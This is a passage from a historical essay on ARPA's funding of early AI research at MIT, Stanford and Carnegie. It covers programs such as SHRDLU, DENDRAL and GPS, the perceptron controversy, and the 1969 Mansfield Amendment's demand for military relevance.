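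The contract did not cover research on time-sharing, although the laboratory had to build a time-sharing system to do its work. As a result, nobody had to write papers about the system and some of the ideas were lost, which McCarthy regretted. He interpreted AI broadly, though. The 1969 proposal includes work on proving programs correct, and he supported Donald Knuth and Robert Floyd, two leading theorists of computing, for their first year at Stanford.

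### Carnegie: support for a whole department

Carnegie got its first money from ARPA in 1962 without asking for it. Newell recalled in *An Interview with Allen Newell* (Norberg, 1991) that Licklider had $300,000 to spend within six weeks. Licklider wrote to Bert Green, a psychologist he knew who had become head of Carnegie's psychology department, and offered him the money in return for a letter about research in information processing. Newell and Alan Perlis, who ran the university's computation centre, took charge of the money. Newell said they had not decided what to do with it, and they used it to pay salaries and support students.

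ARPA wanted a proposal the next time, and in 1964 Newell wrote a more serious one for Carnegie to become a centre of excellence. He thought this was when ARPA began funding the university three years ahead. Each year ARPA added another year of funding, so a proposal had to describe only work three years away, and nobody could say much about that. Newell considered it the best funding arrangement he had ever heard of.

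Everyone at Carnegie used the computation centre, so it was hard to tell which expenses belonged to ARPA's research. ARPA agreed to pay 55 per cent of the centre's budget, no questions asked, and the university paid the rest. Carnegie had no AI laboratory, and ARPA supported everyone on the computer science faculty, whatever their subject. Newell recalled that by the late 1960s ARPA was paying about $1.5 million a year for computer science there.

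Carnegie also had ample money from other sources. Newell and Simon ran a National Institute of Mental Health grant estimated at $300,000 to $350,000 a year for seven or eight years. In 1965 the Mellon philanthropies gave Carnegie $5 million, including $1.25 million for research over five years. The computer scientists decided they already had enough, so they set up a committee to give the research money to others in the university.

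Carnegie used different computers from the other two laboratories. It moved from an IBM 650 to a Bendix G-20 in about 1960, and then to a large IBM System/360 around 1965. Both replacements had to serve the whole university. ARPA did not try to influence the IBM decision, even though MIT and Stanford were using PDP-6s and could exchange programs more easily with each other than with Carnegie. Newell said this changed only when Reddy came from Stanford in 1969. Carnegie's faculty was also small, with about seven members in 1971 after Perlis and several theorists had left.

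| | MIT | Stanford | Carnegie |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA support | Part of Project MAC, from 1963 | A contract for AI, from June 1963 | General support for computer science, from 1962 |
| Known sums | About a third of $2.3 million a year | $9.2 million over ten years | $300,000 at first; about $1.5 million a year by the late 1960s, for all computer science |
| Main computers for AI | PDP-6, then PDP-10 | PDP-6 (1966) and PDP-10 (1968) | Bendix G-20, then IBM System/360 |
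| Size | A group under Minsky and Papert | 6 people in 1963, just over 100 in early 1968 | About 7 computer science faculty in 1971 |

### How closely ARPA supervised the work

McCarthy told Aspray that ARPA never criticised or tried to influence what Stanford did with the money. Newell said that Carnegie got no technical direction in the 1960s, then qualified this by saying that Perlis must have had technical conversations with people at the office. Newell did not think he had met an ARPA director before 1970 and could not remember Licklider ever visiting.

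Feigenbaum's account is similar. He hardly saw Licklider or Sutherland, and his early proposals were "little more than a handshake". He thought nobody would have objected if he had dropped his stated topic halfway through a year for one that looked more promising. But ARPA did have some influence. He always showed the office a proposal for comment before submitting it, and the office's suggestions helped get the proposal past ARPA's senior management.

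The paperwork had grown by the end of the decade. Stanford's 1969 proposal is more than 65 pages long without the appendices, lists the researchers on each topic, and commits the robotics group to specific tasks by 1971. McCarthy and Feigenbaum described the mid-1960s from memory about 20 years later, and judging by the proposal, their descriptions do not fit the whole decade.

Newell's remark about doing what Carnegie thought right with the money was part of his explanation of an argument with ARPA in the early 1970s. Carnegie had started to build C.mmp, a computer made of many small processors, with ARPA money it already had. Roberts was furious when he found out, because nobody had asked him. Newell thought Roberts had no grounds for complaint, since Carnegie had not requested anything extra. The remark is good evidence of how Carnegie saw its freedom, but by then the ARPA office no longer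 agreed.

### SHRDLU

The best-known program from MIT's AI group was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his doctoral thesis between 1968 and 1970. Users typed English sentences about coloured blocks, pyramids and a box on a table. The computer simulated the table and a robot arm and drew them on a screen.

In Winograd's sample session, the user first tells the program to pick up a big red block. The simulated arm removes an object from on top of the block and lifts it, and the program prints "OK". The user then types "Grasp the pyramid". There are several pyramids and the user has not mentioned any of them before, so the program replies that it does not understand which one the user means. Next the user asks for a block taller than the one the arm is holding and says to put "it" into the box. The program states its interpretation of "it" and carries out the command. Later it uses a record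 of its goals to answer questions about why it moved particular objects.

SHRDLU turned phrases into small programs. Winograd wrote it in Lisp and Micro-Planner, a language built on top of Lisp that implemented part of Carl Hewitt's design for a language called Planner. In simplified form, "a red cube which supports a pyramid" becomes:

```
(GOAL (IS X1 BLOCK))
(GOAL (COLOR X1 RED))
(EQUAL-SIDES X1)
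(GOAL (IS X2 PYRAMID))
(GOAL (SUPPORT X1 X2))
```

X1 and X2 stand for objects that the program has yet to find. The search works as follows:

1. The first line looks through the stored facts for a block and makes it the value of X1.
2. The second line checks whether that block is red. If not, the program goes back to the first line and tries the next block. This is called backtracking.
3. The third line checks that the sides are equal, since a cube is a block with equal sides.
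4. The last two lines look for a pyramid that the cube supports. If there is none, the program backtracks again and tries another block.

A goal could also call a procedure. For example, the program could pick up a block only if its top was clear. If something was on it, a procedure found a free space and moved the object there. Planner's designers called such procedures theorems, because a statement like "to show A, first show B" can serve as both a logical rule and an instruction.

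Lisp suited this design because its programs are lists. SHRDLU could build the list for a phrase while analysing the sentence and run it immediately. This helped it deal with ambiguity. In "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", the pyramid might already be on the block, or the user might want it moved there. SHRDLU could search for a blue pyramid on a block and reject the first reading if it found none.

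SHRDLU combined grammar, meaning and reasoning more thoroughly than earlier programs, but its success depended on the small size of its world. The program had every relevant fact about the table, and Winograd could define each word in terms of those facts. Neither is possible for ordinary conversation. Winograd later criticized this approach to language.

Project MAC's other important use of Lisp was in symbolic algebra. In 1968 William Martin, Joel Moses and Carl Engelman began MACSYMA, a system that simplified, differentiated and integrated formulas. Moses had already written an integration program much stronger than Slagle's SAINT. At Stanford, the physicist Anthony Hearn developed another Lisp algebra system, REDUCE.

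Stanford put more people and money into robotics than into any other part of its AI project. By spring 1967 it had a camera and a mechanical arm that could find blocks on a table and stack them by size. In the 1969 proposal, McCarthy and colleagues admitted that the work had gone more slowly than they expected. They had found it difficult to make one computer control equipment while serving many users, and had taken years to find enough good researchers who cared mainly about vision. The new target was to build "castles" out of simple blocks by 1971.

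### DENDRAL

Stanford's most influential program of the 1960s was DENDRAL, which was written in Lisp and worked out the structure of organic molecules. Feigenbaum started the project in 1965 with Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, and Bruce Buchanan, who had a doctorate in philosophy. Carl Djerassi, a chemist, supplied much of the chemical knowledge.

A chemist often knows which atoms a molecule contains but not how they are connected. The formula C₂₀H₄₃N, for example, fits more than 14 million structures. A mass spectrometer provides evidence about the structure by breaking molecules into fragments and recording how many there are of each mass. DENDRAL took the formula and this record, called a mass spectrum, and narrowed down the structures by planning, generating and testing.

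A small example is 3-octanone, C₈H₁₆O. It is a ketone, meaning it has a carbon atom joined to an oxygen atom by a double bond and to two other carbon atoms. With carbon as 12, hydrogen as 1 and oxygen as 16, its mass is 128.

1. **Planning.** A ketone tends to break on either side of its carbon–oxygen group, which has a mass of 28. Each of the two resulting fragments can include that group, so their masses add up to 128 + 28 = 156. The program looks for such a pair in the spectrum and finds 57 and 99. It also checks for the same fragments without the group, at 29 and 71. These masses show that there are two carbon atoms on one side and five on the other.
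2. **Generating.** The program lists every structure that fits the plan. There are 33 ketones with this formula, but only eight with two carbon atoms on one side and five on the other, because five carbon atoms can form eight different branches.
3. **Testing.** For each candidate, the program uses rules about how molecules break to predict a spectrum. If the five carbon atoms form a straight chain, one reaction should produce a fragment of mass 72. If there is a branch next to the carbon–oxygen group, the same reaction gives 86. The program compares the predictions with the real spectrum and ranks the candidates.

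DENDRAL's generator used Lederberg's method for listing every possible structure without repetition, so the program could miss the right answer only if a rule wrongly excluded it. The rules came from chemists, and the researchers spent much of their time getting them to explain what they considered reasonable. The project took almost ten years. The National Research Council judged that DENDRAL rivalled expert organic chemists on certain classes of compounds. Its practice of keeping expert knowledge in separate rules later became the model for commercial expert systems.

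ARPA was one of DENDRAL's three main backers. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) paid first, because it hoped to land unmanned spacecraft on other planets and analyse what they found. ARPA then supported the project through McCarthy's contract, and his PDP-6 provided the computer time. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) later paid to make the program more useful to chemists. Feigenbaum told Aspray that NIH had supported his work more than ARPA over the years, though its money was much harder to get. Renewing an NIH grant could take half a year of work, because outside scientists had to review it.

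Feigenbaum credited Taylor, the third director of ARPA's computing office, with giving DENDRAL a contract separate from McCarthy's, but the dates do not quite fit. Taylor left in March 1969. That June the two projects were still applying together under one contract number, and DENDRAL did not get its own ARPA budget until January 1970. Taylor may have agreed to the split before he left.

### The General Problem Solver and production systems

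At Carnegie, Newell, Simon and their students spent much of the 1960s developing the General Problem Solver (GPS), which was meant to solve problems as people do. GPS used a method called means–ends analysis, in which it compared the current situation with the goal, found a difference, and chose an action to reduce it.

In one example, a logic exercise, the program had to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". It had a list of permitted rules and a table showing which rules reduced which kinds of difference between expressions.

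1. R is on the left but should be on the right. The table gives a rule for swapping the two sides of an "and". The result is "(not-P implies Q) and R".
2. The part in brackets contains "implies" but should contain "or". Another rule replaces "not-P implies Q" with "P or Q", which means the same. The result is "(P or Q) and R".
3. P and Q are in the wrong order. Swapping the two sides of the "or" gives "(Q or P) and R", and there are no differences left.

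Often the most useful rule does not yet fit the expression. GPS then sets a new goal of changing the expression until the rule fits, and applies the same method to that goal. Newell and Simon asked students to think aloud while solving such exercises, compared what the students said with the program's steps, and found many similarities.

The method was general in that it did not depend on logic. By the end of the 1960s, Newell and his student George Ernst had applied GPS to 11 kinds of problem, including puzzles and integration. But a person had to supply the rules and the table of differences for each kind, which was often the hardest part. GPS also had very little knowledge of any subject. DENDRAL took the opposite approach and used a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject, even though Feigenbaum had been Simon's student.

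In the later 1960s Newell turned to production systems. A production is a rule with a condition and an action. The system keeps its current information in a working memory. It repeatedly finds a rule whose condition matches the memory and carries out that rule's action, which usually changes the memory.

Newell used this to describe how a person solved the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. One rule might be to add the two letters in a column if both are known. It matches the last column, D + D, so the system records that T is 0 and carries 1. The next column is L + L plus the 1. A second rule is that a number added to itself plus 1 is odd, so the system records that R is odd. Nobody has to specify the order of these steps, because each new fact determines which rules can apply next. A programmer can also add a rule without rewriting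 the others, although the new rule may affect when they apply.

Neither line of work depended much on Lisp. Newell and Simon wrote GPS in IPL.

### Doctorates and where the graduates went

The National Research Council's chart of doctoral dissertations per year from 1956 to 1995 combines AI with related fields and covers all American universities, so it cannot show how many doctorates ARPA paid for. The starting point is also uncertain, because the Council credits Newell with Carnegie's first AI dissertation, in 1957, but Newell told Norberg that he did not have a dissertation.

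Stanford's AI project published 27 doctoral theses between 1963 and 1973, and by 1969 it had ten graduate students working on vision and related problems alone. The interdisciplinary programme that came before Carnegie's computer science department had about 15 students.

The laboratories also treated students differently. McCarthy hired them for particular projects and expected their theses to be relevant, although he interpreted relevance generously. Carnegie paid its students from a common pool, so they could work with anyone they liked. Newell remembered only three students who had worked on his research in those years, and none of them finished a degree.

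The careers of the better-known graduates show a lot of movement between the same few places:

| Researcher | Doctorate | Later positions |
|---|---|---|
| Edward Feigenbaum | Carnegie | Berkeley, then Stanford from 1965 |
| Raj Reddy | Stanford | Stanford faculty, then Carnegie from 1969 |
| Zohar Manna | Carnegie, 1968 | Stanford faculty |
| Cordell Green | Stanford, 1969 | ARPA's computing office, then Stanford again |
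| Terry Winograd | MIT | Stanford from 1973 |

These five are not a representative sample, since histories and interviews are more likely to include people who became prominent. The Council states that graduates of the main centres also took AI to other universities and into companies.

### What ARPA caused and what it joined

In *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, Skinner (2012) regards the freedom ARPA gave researchers as the indispensable part of its contribution. But researchers had similar freedom before ARPA funded them. Wiesner had let McCarthy and Minsky start an AI project after a hallway conversation. When Newell joined RAND, its head of mathematics said he had bought all of Newell's time for the year and was giving it back to him. Newell and Simon's mental health grant was also flexible. ARPA continued this style of funding with much larger sums.

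ARPA funded research on a considerably larger scale than the National Science Foundation. Feigenbaum said that a typical Foundation grant at the time might have been $25,000 to $35,000 a year, and that the most one could expect was $50,000 to $75,000. This would have paid for a very small project but not for a large experimental system. McCarthy recalled that the Foundation bought computers mainly for physicists and other physical scientists. Without ARPA, he probably would not have found anyone to buy him a PDP-6.

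ARPA deserves the most credit at Stanford. McCarthy would probably have done theoretical work anywhere, but the large laboratory and its robotics research depended on the ARPA-funded computer. At MIT, ARPA began funding an AI group that had existed since 1958, which gave it better machines and more people. SHRDLU, developed in this later period, benefited from both, but it also relied on Lisp, which ARPA had not funded.

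The case that ARPA changed the direction of research is weakest at Carnegie. GPS was five years old when Licklider's money arrived, and Newell said he had never needed to ask whether there was money to do something. He agreed that the research expanded because ARPA paid for more students and faculty, but he did not describe any change of direction. He was still grateful for the support, and wrote in 1984 that nothing like it had been "in our wildest imaginings".

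Some important AI research had no ARPA funding. At Argonne National Laboratory, William Miller supported an automatic theorem-proving group that included J. Alan Robinson and Larry Wos. Robinson's resolution method, published in 1965, reduced logical proof to one rule that a computer could apply repeatedly. By 1969 the theorem provers at Stanford were using it. McCarthy also said that the early AI group at the University of Texas, where Woody Bledsoe worked on theorem proving from the late 1960s, got no money from ARPA. He could not say whether another agency would have supported his laboratory, because he had only ever asked ARPA.

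## Two criticisms of ARPA's funding: concentration and military purpose

Critics have made two main complaints about ARPA's funding of AI research. The first is that ARPA gave most of the money to a few universities whose researchers it already knew, and so may have deprived rival ideas of support. The second is that military funding shaped what AI became. The history of neural networks, the main rival to symbolic AI, helps to test both complaints, because the Navy and the Army funded early work on them while ARPA funded symbolic programs.

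### A small circle

Roland and Shiman give the fullest account of the first criticism, that ARPA concentrated its funding in too few places. MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received most of the computing office's money, and people joked that MIT's Project MAC stood for "More Assets for Cambridge". Illinois, Utah and Columbia were also centres of excellence, but they soon dropped out.

The objection to concentrated funding is partly about fairness, since public money went to universities that were already strong. ARPA's money bought computers, which attracted the best students and staff, who then attracted more money. A university without a large machine could hardly compete. The objection is also about ideas, because researchers at the favoured centres had the most influence over journals, conferences and fellowships, so a mistaken view at three or four laboratories could become the view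 of the whole field.

The office's directors were also close to the people they funded. Licklider worked on the proposal for Project MAC with Robert Fano, his former colleague at MIT, and apparently reviewed it alone before sending it to ARPA's director. After leaving ARPA he went to IBM and then back to MIT, where he ran Project MAC. Sutherland supported a new computer graphics programme at Utah and later joined it. In 1972 Roberts recruited Robert Kahn from BBN. Kahn had just turned down an offer to help run Telenet, a company set up to sell computer networking, and had suggested Roberts instead. Roberts left ARPA in 1973 to head the company.

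The office usually filled its vacancies by invitation from the community that held its contracts and sat on its advisory panels. New directors therefore tended to share the opinions of the researchers they would fund.

Roland and Shiman also give most of the arguments in ARPA's defence. Computers were scarce, and so few people were qualified to do the research that anyone fit to run the office would have known the others. The office also made decisions much faster than other agencies did. ARPA's programme managers competed with one another for money and said they were ruthless about dropping projects that failed. Licklider and Sutherland could have made far more money in business. Even computer researchers outside the circle rarely accused the office of favouritism, and most thought the results justified the cost. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's book but withdrew its funding before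 they finished, so their fairly mild verdict does not simply reflect a sponsor's view.

The historian Thomas Haigh, in his *Communications of the ACM* column *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, calls these arrangements "a little too cozy by modern standards" but describes ARPA's early success as "spectacular", citing the internet, computer graphics and time-sharing.

The defence of ARPA is more convincing against the charge of corruption than against the charge that it neglected good ideas. Licklider's scruples about funding McCarthy and BBN do not seem to have extended to MIT, but nobody has shown that he or his successors were corrupt. The office's successes, however, are not evidence of what other researchers would have done with the same money. Most of them were also in fields other than AI, and Roland and Shiman concede that results came more slowly in AI. Judging whether ARPA held back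 good ideas requires examining one that it did not support.

### What a perceptron could and could not do

A neural network consists of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that send signals to one another through connections of adjustable strength. A trainer shows the network examples and changes the connections when it gives a wrong answer, rather than writing rules for it. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed the best-known early network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. Dobson and Mosteirin's *Perceptron* (2025) is about Rosenblatt and his machine.

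A single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, shows how the training works. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1. Suppose it should output 1 whenever at least one input is on, and both weights start at 0. For the inputs (1, 0) the total is 0, so the unit wrongly outputs 0, and the trainer adds 1 to the weight of the active input. The same happens with (0, 1). Both weights are now 1, and the unit is right in all four cases, because the total is 0 with no inputs on, 1 with one on, and 2 with both.

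Rosenblatt proved in 1960 that a procedure of this kind always finds suitable weights in a finite number of steps, if any exist. The result impressed even Marvin Minsky, who had attended the same high school as Rosenblatt and became his main critic.

For some tasks, no working weights exist. One example is "exclusive or" (XOR), where the unit should output 1 when exactly one input is on. With both weights at 1, it gets (1, 1) wrong, so the trainer subtracts 1 from both weights. This returns them to 0, and the training repeats forever. The threshold has to be above 0, or the unit would fire with no inputs on. Each weight must reach the threshold by itself, so the two together exceed it, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

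Adding one more unit solves the problem. If the unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2, the total for (1, 1) falls to 0. Specialists already knew this in 1961, but they lacked a reliable way to train a network with more than one layer of adjustable connections.

Rosenblatt's first machine, the Mark I, had 400 light sensors, 512 middle units and 8 output units. The connections from the sensors to the middle units were fixed, and small motors set the weights between the middle units and the outputs. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert asked how much of an image the middle units would need to take in for such a machine to do certain tasks.

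Their clearest result concerns parity, or whether the number of dark points in an image is odd or even. This is XOR extended to many inputs. They proved that to compute parity, at least one middle unit must be connected to every point in the image. On the Mark I, that unit would have needed 400 connections, but each middle unit could have at most 40.

They proved a similar result about connectedness, which is whether a figure is all in one piece. A broken figure can be drawn so that changing either its left end or its right end makes it whole, but changing both leaves it broken. A perceptron classifies the figure correctly after either single change only if that change pushes the total over the threshold. If no middle unit receives input from both ends, the effects of the two changes add up, so the total is even higher when both ends change, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the broken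 figure as whole. An ordinary computer program can solve both problems easily.

These proofs did not cover networks with several layers of adjustable connections. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" for those networks, and they considered confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people cannot see parity or connectedness at a glance either. He thought the abilities of more complex perceptrons were still mostly unexplored.

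### Who paid for neural networks, and when they stopped

According to a common story, the book ended neural-network research and its funding. *The Perceptron*, an article in the Indian Institute of Science magazine IISc Connect, still repeats this story and says the critique set off the first "AI winter". The best evidence against it comes from interviews with researchers and officials that Olazaran (1991) conducted for his doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*.

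The Office of Naval Research was Rosenblatt's main and perhaps only backer. In July 1958 it held a press event in Washington, where a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. The perceptron compared images by how much they overlapped, so it could not have recognised a square in a new place as the same shape.

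The second large project was at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), where Charles Rosen's group built a network called Minos with 6,600 adjustable connections. The Navy paid for a small start, and the Army then supported the work under two contracts from April 1960 to January 1966. The group trained Minos on military map symbols and on aerial photographs of tanks. In an early test with 75 images of map symbols, Minos was still making about five mistakes per round when the projector broke down after 75 rounds of training. Bernard Widrow led a third group at Stanford University.

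Two of the three projects ended well before the book came out. Widrow's group changed direction around 1965 or 1966 and used its training method successfully in antennas and telephone systems. SRI stopped around the same time, as the Army's money ran out. It hired one of Minsky's students to teach the group Lisp and started work on a robot. Widrow said his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training more than one layer, and Rosen described the same failure.

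Only Rosenblatt carried on. His last perceptron, Tobermory, was meant to see, hear and speak. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to get larger sums from ARPA or the National Science Foundation well before 1969. Denicoff put his own office's grants at $40,000 or $50,000. Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell, remembered him having hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment, which from late 1969 restricted Pentagon research money to work with a direct military use. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and Olazaran could not establish when the cuts came. Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident in July 1971.

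The book appeared too late to have caused the collapse, but its arguments could have, because Minsky had been making them in public since the late 1950s. He and Papert began the book in the early 1960s, partly because they objected to the money going to neural networks. Papert admitted in 1988 that there was "some hostility in the energy behind the research", although in his essay *One AI or Many?* he also compared the usual history to a fairy tale. Minsky consulted for SRI a couple of times, and Rosen complained that he "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business".

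The case against ARPA is less direct. Olazaran cites the sociologist James Fleck's estimate that ARPA provided about three-quarters of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. Fleck believed that this money, together with the cost of computers, effectively kept other groups from competing. SRI's neural-network group did not get a computer for simulations until June 1964, four years into its Army contract, so it had to build its networks as physical machines. When the group asked ARPA to pay for a robot, Rosen needed 18 months to two years to persuade officials, some of whom disliked perceptrons.

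According to Denicoff, Rosenblatt failed because he did not promise a large practical pay-off. If ARPA did turn him down for that reason, it held him to a standard it did not apply to McCarthy or Newell. The best evidence would be the proposals that ARPA rejected, if they survive.

Olazaran returned to the subject in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). According to the official history, Minsky and Papert had proved that neural networks were a dead end. Olazaran argues that this interpretation prevailed because symbolic AI had become established, with its own system for allocating resources and structure of authority. The evidence left room for other interpretations, as the revival of neural networks in the late 1980s showed.

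Olazaran is convincing about how people came to read the book, since a proof about networks with one layer cannot settle what networks with several layers can do. He is less convincing about why the research stopped. His thesis takes it as a principle that technical superiority is the result of a scientific controversy ending, and so cannot explain why the controversy ended. This rules out in advance the explanation Widrow and Rosen gave him, that they had got stuck.

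Most likely, the early neural-network projects failed for technical reasons and ARPA's preferences made it harder for anyone to try again. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, doubted that more money would have helped, because the electronics of the time were not good enough for a large machine. But back-propagation, the training method behind the field's revival, generalised one that Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had published in 1960. The obstacle was therefore at least partly mathematical, and a few more people working on it might have overcome it sooner. The episode supports the complaint about concentration to some extent but does not prove it.

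### Did military purpose shape AI?

The best-known case for military influence is Paul Edwards's *The Closed World* (1996). According to Haigh, Edwards believed that the military problem of command and control fundamentally shaped Licklider's ideas about interactive computing. Edwards wrote that under ARPA, AI became part of an impossible attempt to enclose the United States in "an impenetrable bubble of high technology".

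More recent writers go further. In his dissertation, Johnnie Penn objects to the phrase "good old-fashioned AI", a common name for symbolic AI, because it makes a military legacy seem apolitical. Yarden Katz argues in *Artificial Whiteness* (2020) that AI has consistently served militarism, American imperialism and capitalism, and that the field's changes of technical approach distract from this.

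The evidence for the criticism about military purpose mainly concerns money, careers and official reasons. Haigh reports that military agencies supplied about 80 per cent of federal research and development money in the 1950s, and that ARPA was said to spend more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Licklider had worked on air defence and argued for AI on the grounds that it would serve command and control. Newell had a similar background, and the National Research Council reports that he helped to plan RAND's Systems Research Laboratory, which later became the System Development Corporation.

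Haigh accepts these facts but not the conclusion, because military money was normal in American computing and AI got little of it. IBM earned more in the 1950s from custom military systems than from its new lines of standard computers. He sees the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a small share of plentiful Cold War money to their own obsessions. McCarthy, who grew up in a communist family, visited the Soviet Union five times in the 1960s. Minsky reportedly thought Defense Department money was less corrupting than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have been.

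Philip Agre, who trained in AI at MIT in the 1980s and later became a critic of the field, came to a similar view. He wrote that if AI was a servant of the military, "it enjoyed a wildly indulgent master". Agre did not witness the 1960s himself. His remark fits what McCarthy, Newell and Feigenbaum said about being left alone, but all three had an interest in describing their research as independent.

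Much of this evidence is compatible. Edwards explains why the government paid, Haigh explains what the researchers wanted, and an agency can fund research for one reason while the researchers do it for another. Similarly, the Pentagon was by far the biggest source of money for AI even though AI was a small part of its spending. The disagreement is over whether military money changed the research itself. Even an indulgent patron could have changed it without giving any orders, by choosing whom to fund.

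One way to find out is to compare military-funded research with similar work that had civilian backers. Newell and Simon had both military and civilian sponsors, and Newell described no change of direction between them. Civilian agencies also helped pay for DENDRAL. In Edinburgh, Donald Michie's laboratory, supported by Britain's civilian Science Research Council, built Freddy, a robot similar to the American ones. None of these cases is fully independent of military-funded research, because the Americans had worked in military-funded laboratories and the British followed their research closely. Even so, researchers did not need a military sponsor to want to build this kind of AI.

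Neural networks make the argument even harder to defend. The armed services funded both neural networks and symbolic AI, and neural networks lost support even though they had the more obvious military use, recognising tanks in photographs. Military purpose in general therefore cannot explain why symbolic AI came to dominate, although the preferences of one military office might. Katz's account covers both approaches because he treats the technical differences between them as unimportant, but for the same reason it cannot explain why researchers wrote programs like SHRDLU or DENDRAL and not others.

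In 1969 Congress made military relevance a condition of funding, which provides a better test of whether military needs had shaped the research. If they had, the new condition should have made little difference, whereas researchers who had been following their own interests would have had to change their subjects, or at least how they described them.

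## The demand for military relevance, 1969–1977

In November 1969 Congress made military relevance a legal condition of Pentagon research money, and eleven months later it relaxed the requirement. ARPA did not disqualify any of its projects under the new law. AI researchers felt a bigger change in 1975, when DARPA's new director, George Heilmeier, told its computing office to focus most of its AI research on defence problems. He did not plan to cut the AI budget for the coming year, but the same money now had to pay for applied work as well.

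### The Mansfield Amendment

The amendment came out of the Vietnam War. According to the National Research Council, the public was increasingly worried about the "military-industrial complex" and the military's influence over academic science. Congress was also losing patience with student protesters. On 18 November 1969 President Nixon signed an act requiring universities to withhold National Science Foundation money for two years from anyone they found to have seriously disrupted the institution. He signed the year's defence authorisation act the next day.

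Section 203 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 91-121* (1969) prohibited the Pentagon from spending funds authorized by the act on research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969) called the provision the "Fulbright Amendment", because Senator J. William Fulbright of Arkansas had introduced it. The newspaper thought it could end most Defense Department grants at Harvard but probably would not. Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield championed the provision, which became known as the Mansfield Amendment. He complained that the Pentagon had spent $400 million in the previous year on research unrelated to its mission. According to Physics Today, officials replied that the $400 million was the total for relatively basic research, much of which did relate to military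 needs.

The Mansfield Amendment dates from 1969, though some accounts give 1973. By 1973, its original wording had been out of force for more than two years.

In April 1970 Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, how the Pentagon had applied the law. The answer, GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, came that June. The armed services and two Pentagon agencies had reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects:

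| | Projects reviewed | Projects disqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 |

The disqualified projects accounted for $8.8 million, about 2 per cent of the $379 million available for basic research that year. The long-term loss was larger, because the services paid for projects a year or so at a time and would probably have renewed many of them. The Navy dropped a 14-year study of diet and tooth decay on the grounds that most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. The Air Force dropped a study of the migration of whistling swans, which was supposed to help pilots avoid hitting them.

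Nobody at the Pentagon had defined "direct and apparent", so decisions depended on who reviewed the project. Army headquarters reinstated 14 of 28 projects that its own research office had rejected. In the Navy's general physics programme, the first reviewers rejected five of 200 projects and their superiors rejected 47. Officials told GAO that the right phrases could make nearly any project look relevant.

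ARPA's managers had to write a statement for each project explaining the work, the broad problem it belonged to and at least one possible military use. GAO thought ARPA had interpreted the law more broadly than the services had, and it questioned several of ARPA's behavioural science projects. The largest was a $9.6 million plan for two universities to develop computer tools for behavioural scientists. GAO did not look closely at ARPA's AI projects, so its review does not show how convincing the statements for those projects were.

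ARPA's director explained the perfect score differently. He told a House committee that he had reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968 and had already pushed the agency towards military research. The new law, he said, mainly meant putting each project's relevance in writing. He had an obvious interest in telling Congress this, and Newell remembered no technical direction from ARPA in those years. From January 1970, however, every request for a new or extended project did have to include a section on its relevance to ARPA's mission. At this stage, ARPA's researchers could keep working on the same subjects as long as someone described the work in military terms.

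In April 1970 the House Armed Services Committee called the restriction "fraught with danger", and in May the House voted to drop it for the following year, as reported in Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970). Meanwhile the Pentagon was applying the restriction more widely than it had to, and using it to stop some projects funded with money from earlier years.

Mansfield wanted to keep the restriction, and the result was a compromise. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 91-441* (7 October 1970) dropped the words "direct", "apparent" and "specific". A project now needed only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", as determined by the Secretary of Defense. Congress added that the government should spend more on basic research and that a larger share of the money should go through the National Science Foundation.

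The National Research Council therefore overstates the law's effect when it describes Roberts and his successors as having to justify AI by its "immediate utility" to the military. The strict version of the law applied to only one year's funding. After that, the law would have allowed almost anything a Secretary of Defense was willing to justify.

### A separate budget for AI

There were also changes within ARPA. After Lawrence Roberts took over the computing office in 1969, he set up a formal AI programme with its own subprogrammes and budget line. Until then, much of the AI money at MIT had been a share of Project MAC, and at Carnegie it had been mixed with funding for the rest of computer science, so outsiders had no clear figure for AI spending to question.

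Once there was such a figure, the office had to defend it to the Pentagon, the administration and Congress, and needed results to do so. ARPA began asking for interim reports and more tangible products. Researchers felt that it was restricting them, and the National Research Council agrees that to some extent it was.

Roberts was an unlikely person to steer AI toward military work. In Norberg (1989), *An Interview with Lawrence G. Roberts*, he said that he had largely avoided military systems throughout his career and usually found them too primitive to deserve much attention. The new budget line was probably a way to manage a growing field and explain it to Congress, but it also gave later critics a specific item to criticize.

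Critics of AI research had more arguments to draw on after 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill published a sceptical survey of AI in Britain. The Defense Department responded by setting up a panel, known as the American Study Group, to assess DARPA's AI programme. The panel included several leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions as Lighthill.

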